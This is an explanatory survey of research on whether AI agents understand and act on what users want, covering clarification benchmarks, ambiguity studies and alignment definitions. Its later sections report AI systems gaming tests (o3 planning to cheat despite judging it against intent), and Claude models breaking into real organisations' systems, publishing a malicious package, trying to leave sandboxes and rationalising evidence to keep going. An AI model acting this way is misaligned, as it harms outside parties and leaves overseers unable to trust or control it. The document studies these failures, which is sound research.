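Agents asked about missing goals more than six times as often as about missing constraints, although both concern what the user wants. This is probably because an agent gets stuck without a goal, but has no obvious reason to stop over a missing constraint when it can finish the job anyway.

The 0% in the last row is partly a result of the design, since an agent can't obey a rule it has never seen. But most people would want some of these rules followed without having to state them. In one task, an agent asked to create a storage bucket read a file of root credentials when the instruction no longer restricted access. It had left the file alone when given the complete instruction.

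Agents received no answers to their questions, so the low completion rates include runs in which they sensibly stopped to ask. To estimate the effect of answering, Huang and colleagues replaced the results of those runs with results from the complete version. Success with a missing goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, but success with missing constraints rose only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents had rarely asked when constraints were missing.

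The harness also affects how often an agent asks. With the same five models, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A low rate therefore doesn't prove that the model overlooked the gap.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied maintenance jobs such as deleting an old branch of a project or rolling back a release. For each of 69 jobs, they wrote 32 instructions (2,208 in all) and kept the environment and the correct action the same. The instructions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do.

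Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but vaguer intent didn't have the same effect. As the intended action became less clear over four steps, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness asked in 30%, 34%, 63% and 50% of runs. Ji and colleagues argue that an agent that finds several old branches can ask which one the user means, whereas an agent given a vague purpose has nothing concrete to ask about.

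Agents usually failed when they guessed the target. When agents acted on the most precise descriptions, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. That rate fell to 8.6% when they acted on the least precise descriptions, and they usually failed because they had picked an object that seemed plausible from the context.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread through a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%), although greater possible damage is a stronger reason to ask. These agents used fairly small or inexpensive models, though, and worked without the usual confirmation prompts. They also differed greatly in how often they asked, with Haiku 4.5 asking in about 40% of all runs and DeepSeek V4 in 1.7%.

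### Seeing the gap and acting anyway

An agent that doesn't ask may have missed the gap in the instruction, or it may have recognised the gap and guessed. In either case, it doesn't know what the user wants, so it isn't acting against a known wish. Researchers can tell the two failures apart by separately checking what the model knows.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested this with 16 tasks, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations are under that name. They varied what the agent's search returned. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

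| Matching reservations | What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first one only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first one and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first one and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier agents could report the count correctly when the researchers asked about it separately. Yet most of those agents acted in at least a quarter of the runs where they saw only the count. This is good evidence that they guessed despite having the information that revealed the gap.

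The newest models always opened the second reservation when they saw the count, and then never cancelled either one. An older model, gpt-oss-120b, behaved similarly when it reasoned more. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased how often it opened the second reservation from under 10% to over 90%, and at high effort it acted in fewer than 5% of runs with two matches.

If the search returns only the first matching reservation, even a careful agent can't tell that the request is ambiguous and has no reason to ask which one the user means. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same whether there is one match or two, it must act before asking its first question equally often in both cases. When they added a second customer with the same name and postcode to τ-bench, and the search returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong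 account in about a quarter of conversations. A search that also checked the customer's street largely solved the problem.

More information can also make a model less likely to ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous. But when asked to answer the questions, the models nearly always gave an answer, and even those that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Given relevant passages from Wikipedia, the models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often.

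The gap between what these models recognised and what they did may be smaller than it looks, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewarded the models for answering rather than for saying that a question was unclear. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, found both kinds of failure in software repair. They took 500 real reports of software problems and had GPT-4o write a vaguer version of each. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered questions from the full report. The researchers checked whether agents asked questions when given the vague reports but not the complete ones.

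When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the vague reports. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, that fell to 18%, and the model asked needlessly about 3% of the complete reports. The second prompt added no information about the reports, so the model could evidently recognise many of the gaps it had not asked about under the first. Llama 3.1 70B also asked about nearly all the vague reports under the second prompt, but it asked about 93% of the complete ones too, so it was poor at telling them apart. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it detected the gaps.

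When the researchers required agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 89% as often with vague reports as it did with complete ones. Not all of this improvement came from learning what users wanted. The vague reports left out error messages as well as descriptions of how the program should behave, and an agent can sometimes reproduce an error itself. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked roughly four questions per report, mostly about things they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, including some it could have answered from the code.

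### Working out a hidden goal

A model may notice that part of a wish is missing and still be unable to work out what it is. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested this with 500 planning problems. In each, a simulated human has a goal with several parts, and the model receives only some of them. The model also receives the plan the human expects the robot to follow, which provides clues to the missing parts. For example, if the plan has a rover calibrate its camera for a particular target, the human may want a picture of that target.

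The researchers first had each model name the human's full goal, and none asked a question. This is weak evidence that the models overlooked the gap in the instruction, since the prompt called for an answer. In a second experiment, the prompt told the models to ask questions, another language model answered as the human, and the models tried again. The table shows the share of hidden goal parts that two open models found, with the same wording for the final request.

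| Type of problem | Gemma 4 26B, before questions | Gemma, after | Qwen3.5 27B, before questions | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 33% | 66% | 44% | 47% |
| Making and serving snacks | 49% | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Delivering packages | 37% | 52% | 66% | 57% |
| Exploring with rovers | 48% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Pointing satellites | 30% | 37% | 55% | 51% |

Before asking any questions, even Qwen found every hidden part of the goal without adding unwanted ones in only 15% to 56% of problems, depending on the type of problem. This is evidence of a poor grasp of intent, because the models were trying to identify the goal and had clues to it. Knowing more about people's typical preferences wouldn't have helped much, since a program had generated the goals.

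Asking questions helped Gemma on every type of problem but helped Qwen on only one. Qwen added unwanted parts to 36% of its answers after asking questions, compared with 11% before. The simulated human may have caused part of the problem, because it sometimes listed the whole goal and sometimes wrongly replied that nothing was missing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well either model would use a real person's answers. Both models are also much smaller than the best current ones.

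### Scoring the request separately from the action

An agent's confidence can be low because the request is unclear or because the task is hard, so a single confidence score isn't enough to decide when to ask the user. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the model reports two numbers before each step. Request uncertainty, u, is 0 if the request specifies everything relevant, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference that the request leaves out, and 1 if critical details are missing. Action confidence, c, is the model's estimate that its next action will help complete the task. If u is at least 0.5, the agent asks the user instead of acting.

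This only partly separates instructions that leave the user's wish open from cases where the agent lacks a fact. An open wish should raise u. A missing fact may lower c, but so may anything else that makes the action likely to fail, and no value of c triggers a lookup.

Matsnev tested the method with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which had incomplete instructions. For example, a shopping request might omit the colour, or a household instruction might be reduced to "put a mug somewhere". The main measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were necessary with the share of necessary questions that it asked. The average F1 was 0.46 for shopping and 0.68 for household tasks, about 0.28 higher than with a single confidence score.

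However, an agent that asked about every task would score 0.67, because half its questions would be necessary and it would miss none. In the shop the method scored lower than this, and in the household it scored about the same, though an agent that always asked would put twice as many questions to users as necessary. The models also varied a lot. In the shop, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on roughly 10% of the incomplete requests, and GLM-4.7 on 83%. Across all the tests, the method's average task success was 27.0%, against 28.6% for the simplest method. Matsnev found that models sometimes spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task itself.

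Li and colleagues separate the two gaps more directly. Their system, PROUR, has a model propose several interpretations of the user's goal and estimate the probability of each possible next action under each interpretation. It then splits the total uncertainty about the next action into two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement between interpretations + average uncertainty within each interpretation

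If the interpretations disagree strongly about what to do, the agent asks the user. If only the uncertainty within each interpretation is high, it checks the world. Suppose "later" is equally likely to mean this evening or tomorrow. If the first meaning clearly calls for flight A and the second for flight B, the total uncertainty is one bit, as with a coin toss, and all of it comes from disagreement, so the agent should ask. If the agent thinks under both meanings that the ticket is as likely to allow changes as not, the total is again one bit, but there is no disagreement, so the agent should check the fare rules.

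With small models, PROUR completed 28% of the τ-bench tasks, more than any earlier method in the comparison, and took about two fewer steps than the best of them. But like any list of goals that a model writes, its interpretations may leave out an unusual wish, and the agent may then act without asking.

### Guesses that somebody has to undo

Asking too little is especially harmful when an agent starts work that nobody requested. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) studied robots that watch a person's routine and move objects, such as a cereal bowl for breakfast, before the person needs them. The robots could only move objects, so they couldn't ask first.

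The tests used three simulated households with several weeks of activity. After each unexpected move, GPT-4o mini decided whether the simulated person left the object there, put it back, or took it where it was needed. Net savings are the moves the robot saved the person minus the moves the person made to undo its work, as a percentage of the moves the person would have made alone.

A robot guided only by GPT-4o mini had net savings of −174.5%. For every 100 moves the person would have made without the robot, it added about 175 more moves than it saved. Patel and Chernova's system, GAP, saved 17.7%. A robot that knew exactly what the person would do next saved 44.4%, which is close to the maximum possible.

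The first robot received up to 14 days of the person's activity in its prompt but no other help in using it. GAP used the same small model to group past actions into goals, such as a cereal breakfast, then learned how and when the person usually pursued each one. It also learned which of its moves the person tended to accept, and it didn't immediately repeat a move they had just undone. Both robots had evidence about the person and used the same model, so GAP's advantage came from how it used the evidence, not from more world knowledge.

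The size of the difference depends on the simulated person. With a scripted person who never deliberately put objects back, the simple robot saved 19.5%. GPT-4o mini is also weak by current standards, and no real people took part. But the study shows why recordings are a poor test of such robots. Two earlier methods had F1 scores above 0.6 when the researchers compared their moves with recorded behaviour, but their scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002 when the simulated person could react.

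### What a question costs

Asking about everything isn't a good alternative, because people may stop reading the questions. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Many of those approvals may be sensible, but a person who expects to approve everything is more likely to miss a request they should refuse.

People also differ in how they want an agent to ask. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) treats this as a preference that an assistant should remember. Some users want it to fill gaps with safe defaults, some want all the questions at once, and others want one at a time. Knowing when to ask therefore depends partly on knowing the user.

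An agent can also act on an assumption and tell the user what it assumed. Zhao and colleagues consider this acceptable if the user can still undo the action. When they made actions reversible for 13 earlier agents, those that had held back acted more often. But 12 of the agents had runs in which they acted after seeing a count of two records, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the second record in at most half of those runs.

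Some wishes don't exist until the agent provides information. *AcCoRD* (2026) calls these triggered preferences and points out that direct questions can't elicit them. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight may have no view about departure times until the agent looks up the flight and shows her that it leaves at five in the morning.

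## Does an agent that knows what its user wants act on it?

The agents that cancelled one of two reservations without asking didn't know which one the user meant. An agent could also know what its user wants and do something else, like the robot that boxes the jigsaw after its owner asked it to leave the puzzle alone. In 2013, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, argued that a more intelligent system could still do this.

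Bensinger argued that an AI can understand a wish perfectly and still have no reason to grant it. He was answering critics who said that an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous must also be able to understand what people mean, so its designers only have to tell it to do what they mean. But the designers give the AI a goal before it can understand them, and it may keep pursuing that goal once it is intelligent enough to see that they wanted something else. Similarly, people can learn that natural selection favoured sex because it produces children, and still use contraception.

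### What GPT-4 changed

By 2023, language models could discuss human values quite sensibly. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this removed a difficulty MIRI's researchers had expected. He accepts that they never doubted a very intelligent system would understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. His argument is about a function that people can query about any outcome and that judges it about as well as an ordinary person would. A system that understands values might not provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent, but GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

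Barnett takes an example from a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because the order leaves out everything else he cares about. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of how AI could go wrong. Barnett didn't expect language models to fail dramatically on such tasks, because they generally do what people mean.

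Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, replied that he had never expected a very intelligent system to have trouble predicting human judgements. He said the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes the right goal harder to instil. Another critic said that you can also find out what is good by phoning a stranger, but the call doesn't put the stranger's values into a machine. A commenter on the other side asked for evidence that GPT-4 only predicts people's preferences and doesn't share them.

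Both sides agree that models understand ethics, so asking whether they do cannot settle that question. A year later, Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour, saying that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. Researchers can check this, and where a model did something else, they can check whether it knew what the user wanted.

### A definition that researchers can test

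Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed a way to identify such exceptions. They studied Codex, the OpenAI model that later suggested goals for ELLM. They found it unclear what it would mean for a language model to intend something, so they replaced "trying to do what the user wants" with conditions that can be tested experimentally. They call a model misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and if it can both output A and tell whether a user wants A or B.

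By this definition, the robot that heard its owner's request and boxed the pieces anyway is misaligned. The robot that drops the jigsaw because it can't carry it is not misaligned, and neither is one that has no way of learning that its owner has given up on the puzzle.

Here, a model counts as "capable" of a task if researchers can get it to do the task with a better prompt or a little extra training, or if it can do something else that requires the same ability. It still counts as capable if it doesn't use that ability when it goes wrong.

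Chen and colleagues gave Codex programming problems preceded by three solved examples. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, so it was evidently capable of better. This gap was wider in larger models, and telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex was trained to continue text, and code that follows buggy code is likely to have bugs too.

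Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that confusion from the buggy examples was a large factor, since Codex's training data contained plenty of poor code. They didn't test whether Codex could tell when users wanted correct code, which weakens their case. They assumed that it could easily learn to recognise the instruction.

### What o3 answered

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, came closer to testing this with o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes programming and research tasks on which models got high scores by exploiting flaws in the test instead of doing the work. METR found this in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. On one task in another set, o3 eventually did it in every run. In the second set, the model could see how the scoring worked, which may have suggested cheating or made it easier.

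After o3 produced one such plan, the researchers asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its actions did fit the user's intentions. Those cases look more like misunderstandings of the task, or at least don't show that o3 knew it was acting against the user's intentions.

On one task, METR also tried asking o3 to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat. These requests made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of the 20 runs with each prompt. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences. METR knew of only one case of a person cheating this way on its tests, even though people earned more money for higher scores.

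The boat that circled for points had no general knowledge of what its designers intended. Such ignorance doesn't explain o3's behavior, at least on the tasks where it answered "no". It may not have been able to score as high honestly, but it could have made an honest attempt or reported that it was stuck, and METR would presumably have preferred either.

An answer given afterwards shows that the model could make the judgement, which is all the Codex definition requires, but it doesn't prove that the same judgement played any part in choosing the plan. A model might also treat a test as a game in which finding loopholes is fair, although that explanation is harder to defend once the prompt forbids cheating.

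### Recognising a risk and taking it

An agent can also fail to use what it knows about typical preferences. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with 328 records of agents doing something risky in a simulated environment. In one record, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help freeing up space, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered.

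The researchers tested each model in three ways. First, they described the situation and the action in general terms and asked whether the action was risky. Then they showed the model the full record and asked again. Finally, they put the model in the agent's place just before the risky action and let it continue.

| Test | Share of cases passed, by model |
|---|---|
| Recognise the risk from a general description | over 98% |
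| Recognise the risk in the full record | 60.3–88.4% |
| Continue the task safely | 4.8–25.6% |

These figures probably overstate the gap. The right answer to both questions about risk was always "yes", so a model biased towards answering "yes" would have done well. To pass the last test, an agent had to get the highest of four safety scores from another language model, so taking even a small risk counted as a failure.

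But the models had knowledge that they weren't using. When Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines to the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's pass rate on the last test rose from 15.6% to 69.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 18.3% to 55.2%. The rates rose further, to 78.1% and 79.6%, when a second copy of the same model checked each proposed action. The models had already recognised that deleting unchecked files is risky, so the large effect of the guidelines suggests that these agents mostly failed to apply what they knew to the task. Reminding o3 of what the user wanted had hardly any effect, so its failures look more like disregard for the user's wishes.

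Stronger general ability didn't close the gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it. Across the models tested, which date from 2023 to early 2025, the correlation between the two was close to zero (−0.06). Similarly, the small robot models in RobotValues often recognised which value an action served but still didn't choose it.

### Reasoning training and gaming

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for causes of behaviour like o3's. Specification gaming means scoring well by the stated measure in a way that developers or users didn't intend. They tested for it in eight settings, five of which didn't involve programming. In one of those five, a sales agent short of its quota can log an invalid sale. In another, a customer service agent can share a rating link more often with friendly customers than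 with angry ones.

All the models gamed the measure at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. The researchers also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model gamed the measure more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in the settings without programming and 301% in those with it.

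Reasoning training mostly rewards correct answers to mathematical and programming problems. It may therefore teach a model to pursue whatever earns a high score, which would be a change in its disposition. But part of the increase in gaming occurred because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to game anything. The trained models also mentioned the chance to game more often in their reasoning, though the earlier models may have noticed the opportunity without mentioning it.

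Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of the task, or giving it a way to opt out, substantially reduced gaming but didn't end it. METR had found instructions less effective with o3.

### Break-ins during security tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which, unlike in these experiments, people outside the test could be harmed. Claude models were doing security exercises that required them to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

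Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its user data and deleted a record. An internal research model lost its target partway through the exercise and broke into an unrelated system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to end it, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run and also attacked third parties.

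Anthropic, the principal here, wanted the models to solve the exercise but not to attack strangers. The instructions didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models stated about their beliefs. It now says the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and recklessness, pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

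### Mistake or disregard?

If a model attacked a real system only because it was mistaken about where it was, better evidence should have stopped it. To test this, Anthropic's researchers edited the records of three incidents at key points and had the same models continue from there. They measured persistence differently for each model, so the figures in the table are comparable only within a model.

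| Model | What the researchers added or changed | How often it carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, committing to its plan | Nothing | about 45% |
| | Stronger signs that the internet was real | about 45% |
| | A plain statement that the system was real | 0% by the original route |
| Research model, near a real company | Nothing | 94.5% |
| | Details that made the company look fictional | 100% |
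| | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7, finding the real company | Nothing | about 69% |
| | A record showing that the business was years old | about 67% |
| | A notice that access was not permitted | about 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

When asked, Opus 4.7 correctly answered 89% of the time that its target was a real company. But it also answered 75% of the time that it had permission, apparently because it took the company to be taking part in the exercise. Evidence about permission therefore made a difference, while evidence that the company was real did not. The model's error was mainly about what people had agreed to, which is closer to a mistake about intent than to one about T. The error was also careless, because in replays the model's reasoning considered ownership or permission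 only 1.5% of the time, yet when the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it always conceded that nobody had.

The research model made an error about the world. After spending a long time testing whether the internet was real, it concluded that it was inside a complete replica. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked, though it always looked for another target that might be simulated. When it had a permitted way to abandon a broken task, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

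Still, the goal of finishing seems to have influenced the model's conclusion. A separate copy of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from this period pointed to the real internet, but the model had interpreted only 31% of it that way in its own reasoning. When the researchers raised this with the model, it always admitted at least some bias.

Mythos 5 provides the strongest evidence of an agent disregarding what it has noticed. When replays included stronger signs that the internet was real, its reasoning mentioned that the target might be real in about 88% of them, up from about 11%, but it continued just as often. It stopped only when a plain statement said the system was real, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

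An agent that cares about harming strangers doesn't need to be sure that they exist. Let p be the probability that the target is real, B the benefit of solving the exercise if it isn't, and H the harm of attacking it if it is. Attacking is worthwhile only if:

(1 − p) × B > p × H

In one replay, Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. At 5%, attacking makes sense only if breaking into a stranger's system is less than 19 times as bad as solving a practice exercise is good. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. It also correctly pointed out that its next step wasn't harmful in itself, but that step was part of working towards publishing the package. Across similar conversations in which the model had admitted some chance of harm, it went back to being certain that nothing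 was real 56% of the time, and stopped or limited what it was doing only 7% of the time.

### Beliefs that follow the task

Mythos 5's stated belief is suspect. Separate copies of the model, looking at one output at a time, judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified the systems as real in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies hadn't seen the instructions, which stated that there was no internet access and so gave the model good reason to expect a simulation.

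However, an agent should grow more confident as evidence accumulates, as the robot did when the owner kept returning the hammer to the windowsill. Mythos 5 instead became less likely to acknowledge possible real-world effects. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged them in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. By the time it published the package, that rate had fallen to nearly zero, although the model had seen much more of the real internet. It also acknowledged harm twice as often, 27% against 13%, when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic considers this effect modest and regards its attempts to read the model's internal state as inconclusive.

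The four ways a robot can go wrong are harder to separate when its beliefs depend on what it is trying to do, as these models' stated beliefs apparently did. A model trained to finish tasks may treat inconvenient evidence as part of the exercise, then act reasonably on its false conclusion. The Codex definition still counts this as misalignment if the model can recognise the evidence in other circumstances, as Mythos 5 could. In ordinary terms, though, it lies between an honest mistake and knowing disobedience.

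Another result suggests that the problem lay partly in how the model balanced its instructions against its tendency to continue what it was already doing. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. In both cases, the principal wanted the same thing and the reminder was still in the model's context.

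All these replays have limits. They start partway through a run, so in some cases the model may partly be continuing harmful behaviour from earlier in the record. Other language models graded most of the results, and the edited records couldn't perfectly reproduce the original exercises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute that may turn out to be informative. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions there too, but the testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a hidden connection can't explain those actions.

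### Newer models and different training

Anthropic also built two simulations of such situations and ran its models in them. In one, a security exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. In the other, models doing ordinary technical work couldn't finish without trying to get out of their sandbox, the isolated environment they run in.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
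|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rates don't simply rise or fall with ability. Mythos 5.1, the most capable of these models, never tried to leave the sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the security exercises. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

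The security exercise also doesn't show whether harmful actions came from a mistake or from disregard. Whenever a model did something severely harmful in the exercise, its reasoning described the environment, or at least the people in it, as fake, and this time it was right. A model that behaves well only towards targets it considers real has to be able to tell which targets are real, and Mythos 5 was poor at that.

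Training offers better evidence that disposition can change separately from knowledge. Anthropic had developed exercises in which the task is impossible and the model is rewarded for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these exercises and another without them. The two versions scored similarly on the alignment tests of the time, but staff found the version trained without the exercises much more usable, so the company released that one.

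Anthropic's researchers later resumed training from a checkpoint partway through Mythos 5's training, using a wider set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model about 4.1, and the new version about 2.8. The released model and the new version had both started from the checkpoint's knowledge of software, networks and what people object to. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the exercises out.

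## Is added world knowledge mistaken for progress in alignment?

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 exercises in accepting failure, which weren't lessons about software or networks. Lessons about software or networks might also count as alignment work under some definitions of alignment, but not under the one Paul Christiano proposed in 2018.

### Motive and competence

Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants, and compares it to a human assistant. Suppose the assistant goes out to buy apples because he thinks his employer likes them, but she prefers oranges. He is still aligned with her, because he is trying to get her what she wants. If he knew everything about her, he would make fewer mistakes and be a better assistant, but he wouldn't be more aligned.

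This definition of alignment excludes both world knowledge and knowledge of the principal's intent. Knowledge still matters a little when an assistant has very little of it, since Christiano doubts that "aligned" means much for an assistant that can't even recognise the person it works for.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, described the definition as dividing the problem into motivation and competence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, found the division useful but objected to what fell under competence, which included helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. Dai considered both problems crucial and urgent, and thought leaving them out of "alignment" implied they mattered less. He also believed others had used the word more broadly before Christiano did, so anyone who called alignment the most urgent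 problem could easily be misunderstood.

Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to imply a ranking of research, and regretted giving urgency as a reason for his own definition. He kept the narrow meaning because he thought the problems were different in kind and wanted to discuss and compare them separately. He asked whether the broader meaning included making an AI better at predicting the world, since better predictions lead to better outcomes. He wrote that a definition that didn't distinguish alignment from capabilities was a "non-starter". Dai thought the broader meaning did include improving some predictions, especially those where an error could be catastrophic. He suggested calling the narrow problem "motivation" and keeping "alignment" for the broad one.

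Their disagreement is only partly about words. Shah expected a well-motivated AI to realise fairly easily that it should help people understand their values. Dai agreed, but thought that helping them would be much harder. A well-meaning adviser can, after all, give bad advice. Still, all three distinguish motive from competence. "Progress in alignment" can therefore mean progress in either, and a reader who assumes Christiano's meaning may mistake a gain in competence for a gain in motive.

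### Competence as alignment

Some researchers explicitly count competence as part of alignment. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) makes it the first of three "scopes", covering the knowledge, skills and behaviours that a model needs for its intended purpose. On this view, a hospital is aligning a model when it teaches the model which drugs the hospital stocks. Under "task reliability", the common concept that Jha and colleagues identify, a system is misaligned if its output falls short of the most competent output in any respect. By that definition, a system that gets better at its task also becomes better aligned, so it isn't a mistake to call the improvement progress in alignment.

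The customer in Overcooked is no better off with an agent that misunderstands the cutting board than with one that ignores the order, but the cause of the failure matters for predicting what more knowledge will do. Jha and colleagues give the example of training a model to make up fewer facts. This makes the model more reliable, but it also makes a badly motivated system more effective, so researchers who worry about AI systems seizing control may object unless the training comes with other safeguards. The same result can therefore be progress under one meaning of alignment and a setback under another.

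Papers don't always make clear which meaning of "alignment" they use. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) analysed research on language processing and found that studies often don't specify what a system should align with or whose values count, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Goals in ordinary language

Knowledge can also prevent errors that people usually blame on a badly chosen goal. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued this about language agents when GPT-4 was among the best models. In these agents, a language model does the planning, and the agent's goals, beliefs and plans are stored as sentences in a file.

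In one of their examples, researchers wanted an earlier agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent would get the instruction to put the red brick on the blue one, and would have its model's knowledge that flipping a brick isn't stacking it. In another example, an agent trained where chests were common and keys scarce learned to collect keys for their own sake. A language agent that knows what keys are for has no reason to collect more keys than there are chests.

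These gains are real, and they come from knowledge. The designer no longer has to express a goal as a formula, because the model can already interpret a word like "stack" roughly as people mean it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought the benefit large enough to change estimates of catastrophic risk. They started from another philosopher's estimates, which implied about a 10% chance that advanced AI would escape human control with disastrous results. In two illustrative calculations, they lowered this to 1.9% and 0.05% to account for language agents.

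The argument depends on the language model pursuing the goal in the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether a future model might have goals of its own and work them into a plan for, say, a Valentine's Day party. They reply that nobody tells the model its output controls an agent, that its parameters don't change while the agent runs, and that people could read anything it saved for later.

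The first reply is weaker now that developers train models specifically to work as agents. Much of that training uses reinforcement learning, so someone again has to choose a reward, and the difficulty moves from the agent to the model inside it. METR gave o3 its tasks in plain English, and o3 planned to cheat even though it could identify its plan as contrary to the user's intention. Knowing what words mean, which prevents the Lego agent's mistake, doesn't prevent this kind of cheating.

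An agent needs facts about the world to carry out any wish, however well it understands the wish. Those facts raise its success rate whoever is asking, so the rate may rise without the agent understanding people any better.

### One score, two causes

Suppose an agent succeeds only if it chooses the right goal and then carries it out:

P(success) = P(right goal) × P(carries it out, given the right goal)

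If an agent chooses the right goal 80% of the time and carries it out 70% of the time, it succeeds in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of cases. If its developers then teach it more about the world, so that it carries out its goals 95% of the time, its success rate rises to 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%, although it understands its users no better. With its old skills, even a perfect understanding of its users would have raised its success rate only to 70%.

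The next table divides up the cases, assuming that the agent is equally skilled at right and wrong goals.

| What happens | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the right goal | 56% | 76% |
| Fails at the right goal | 24% | 4% |
| Carries out a wrong goal | 14% | 19% |
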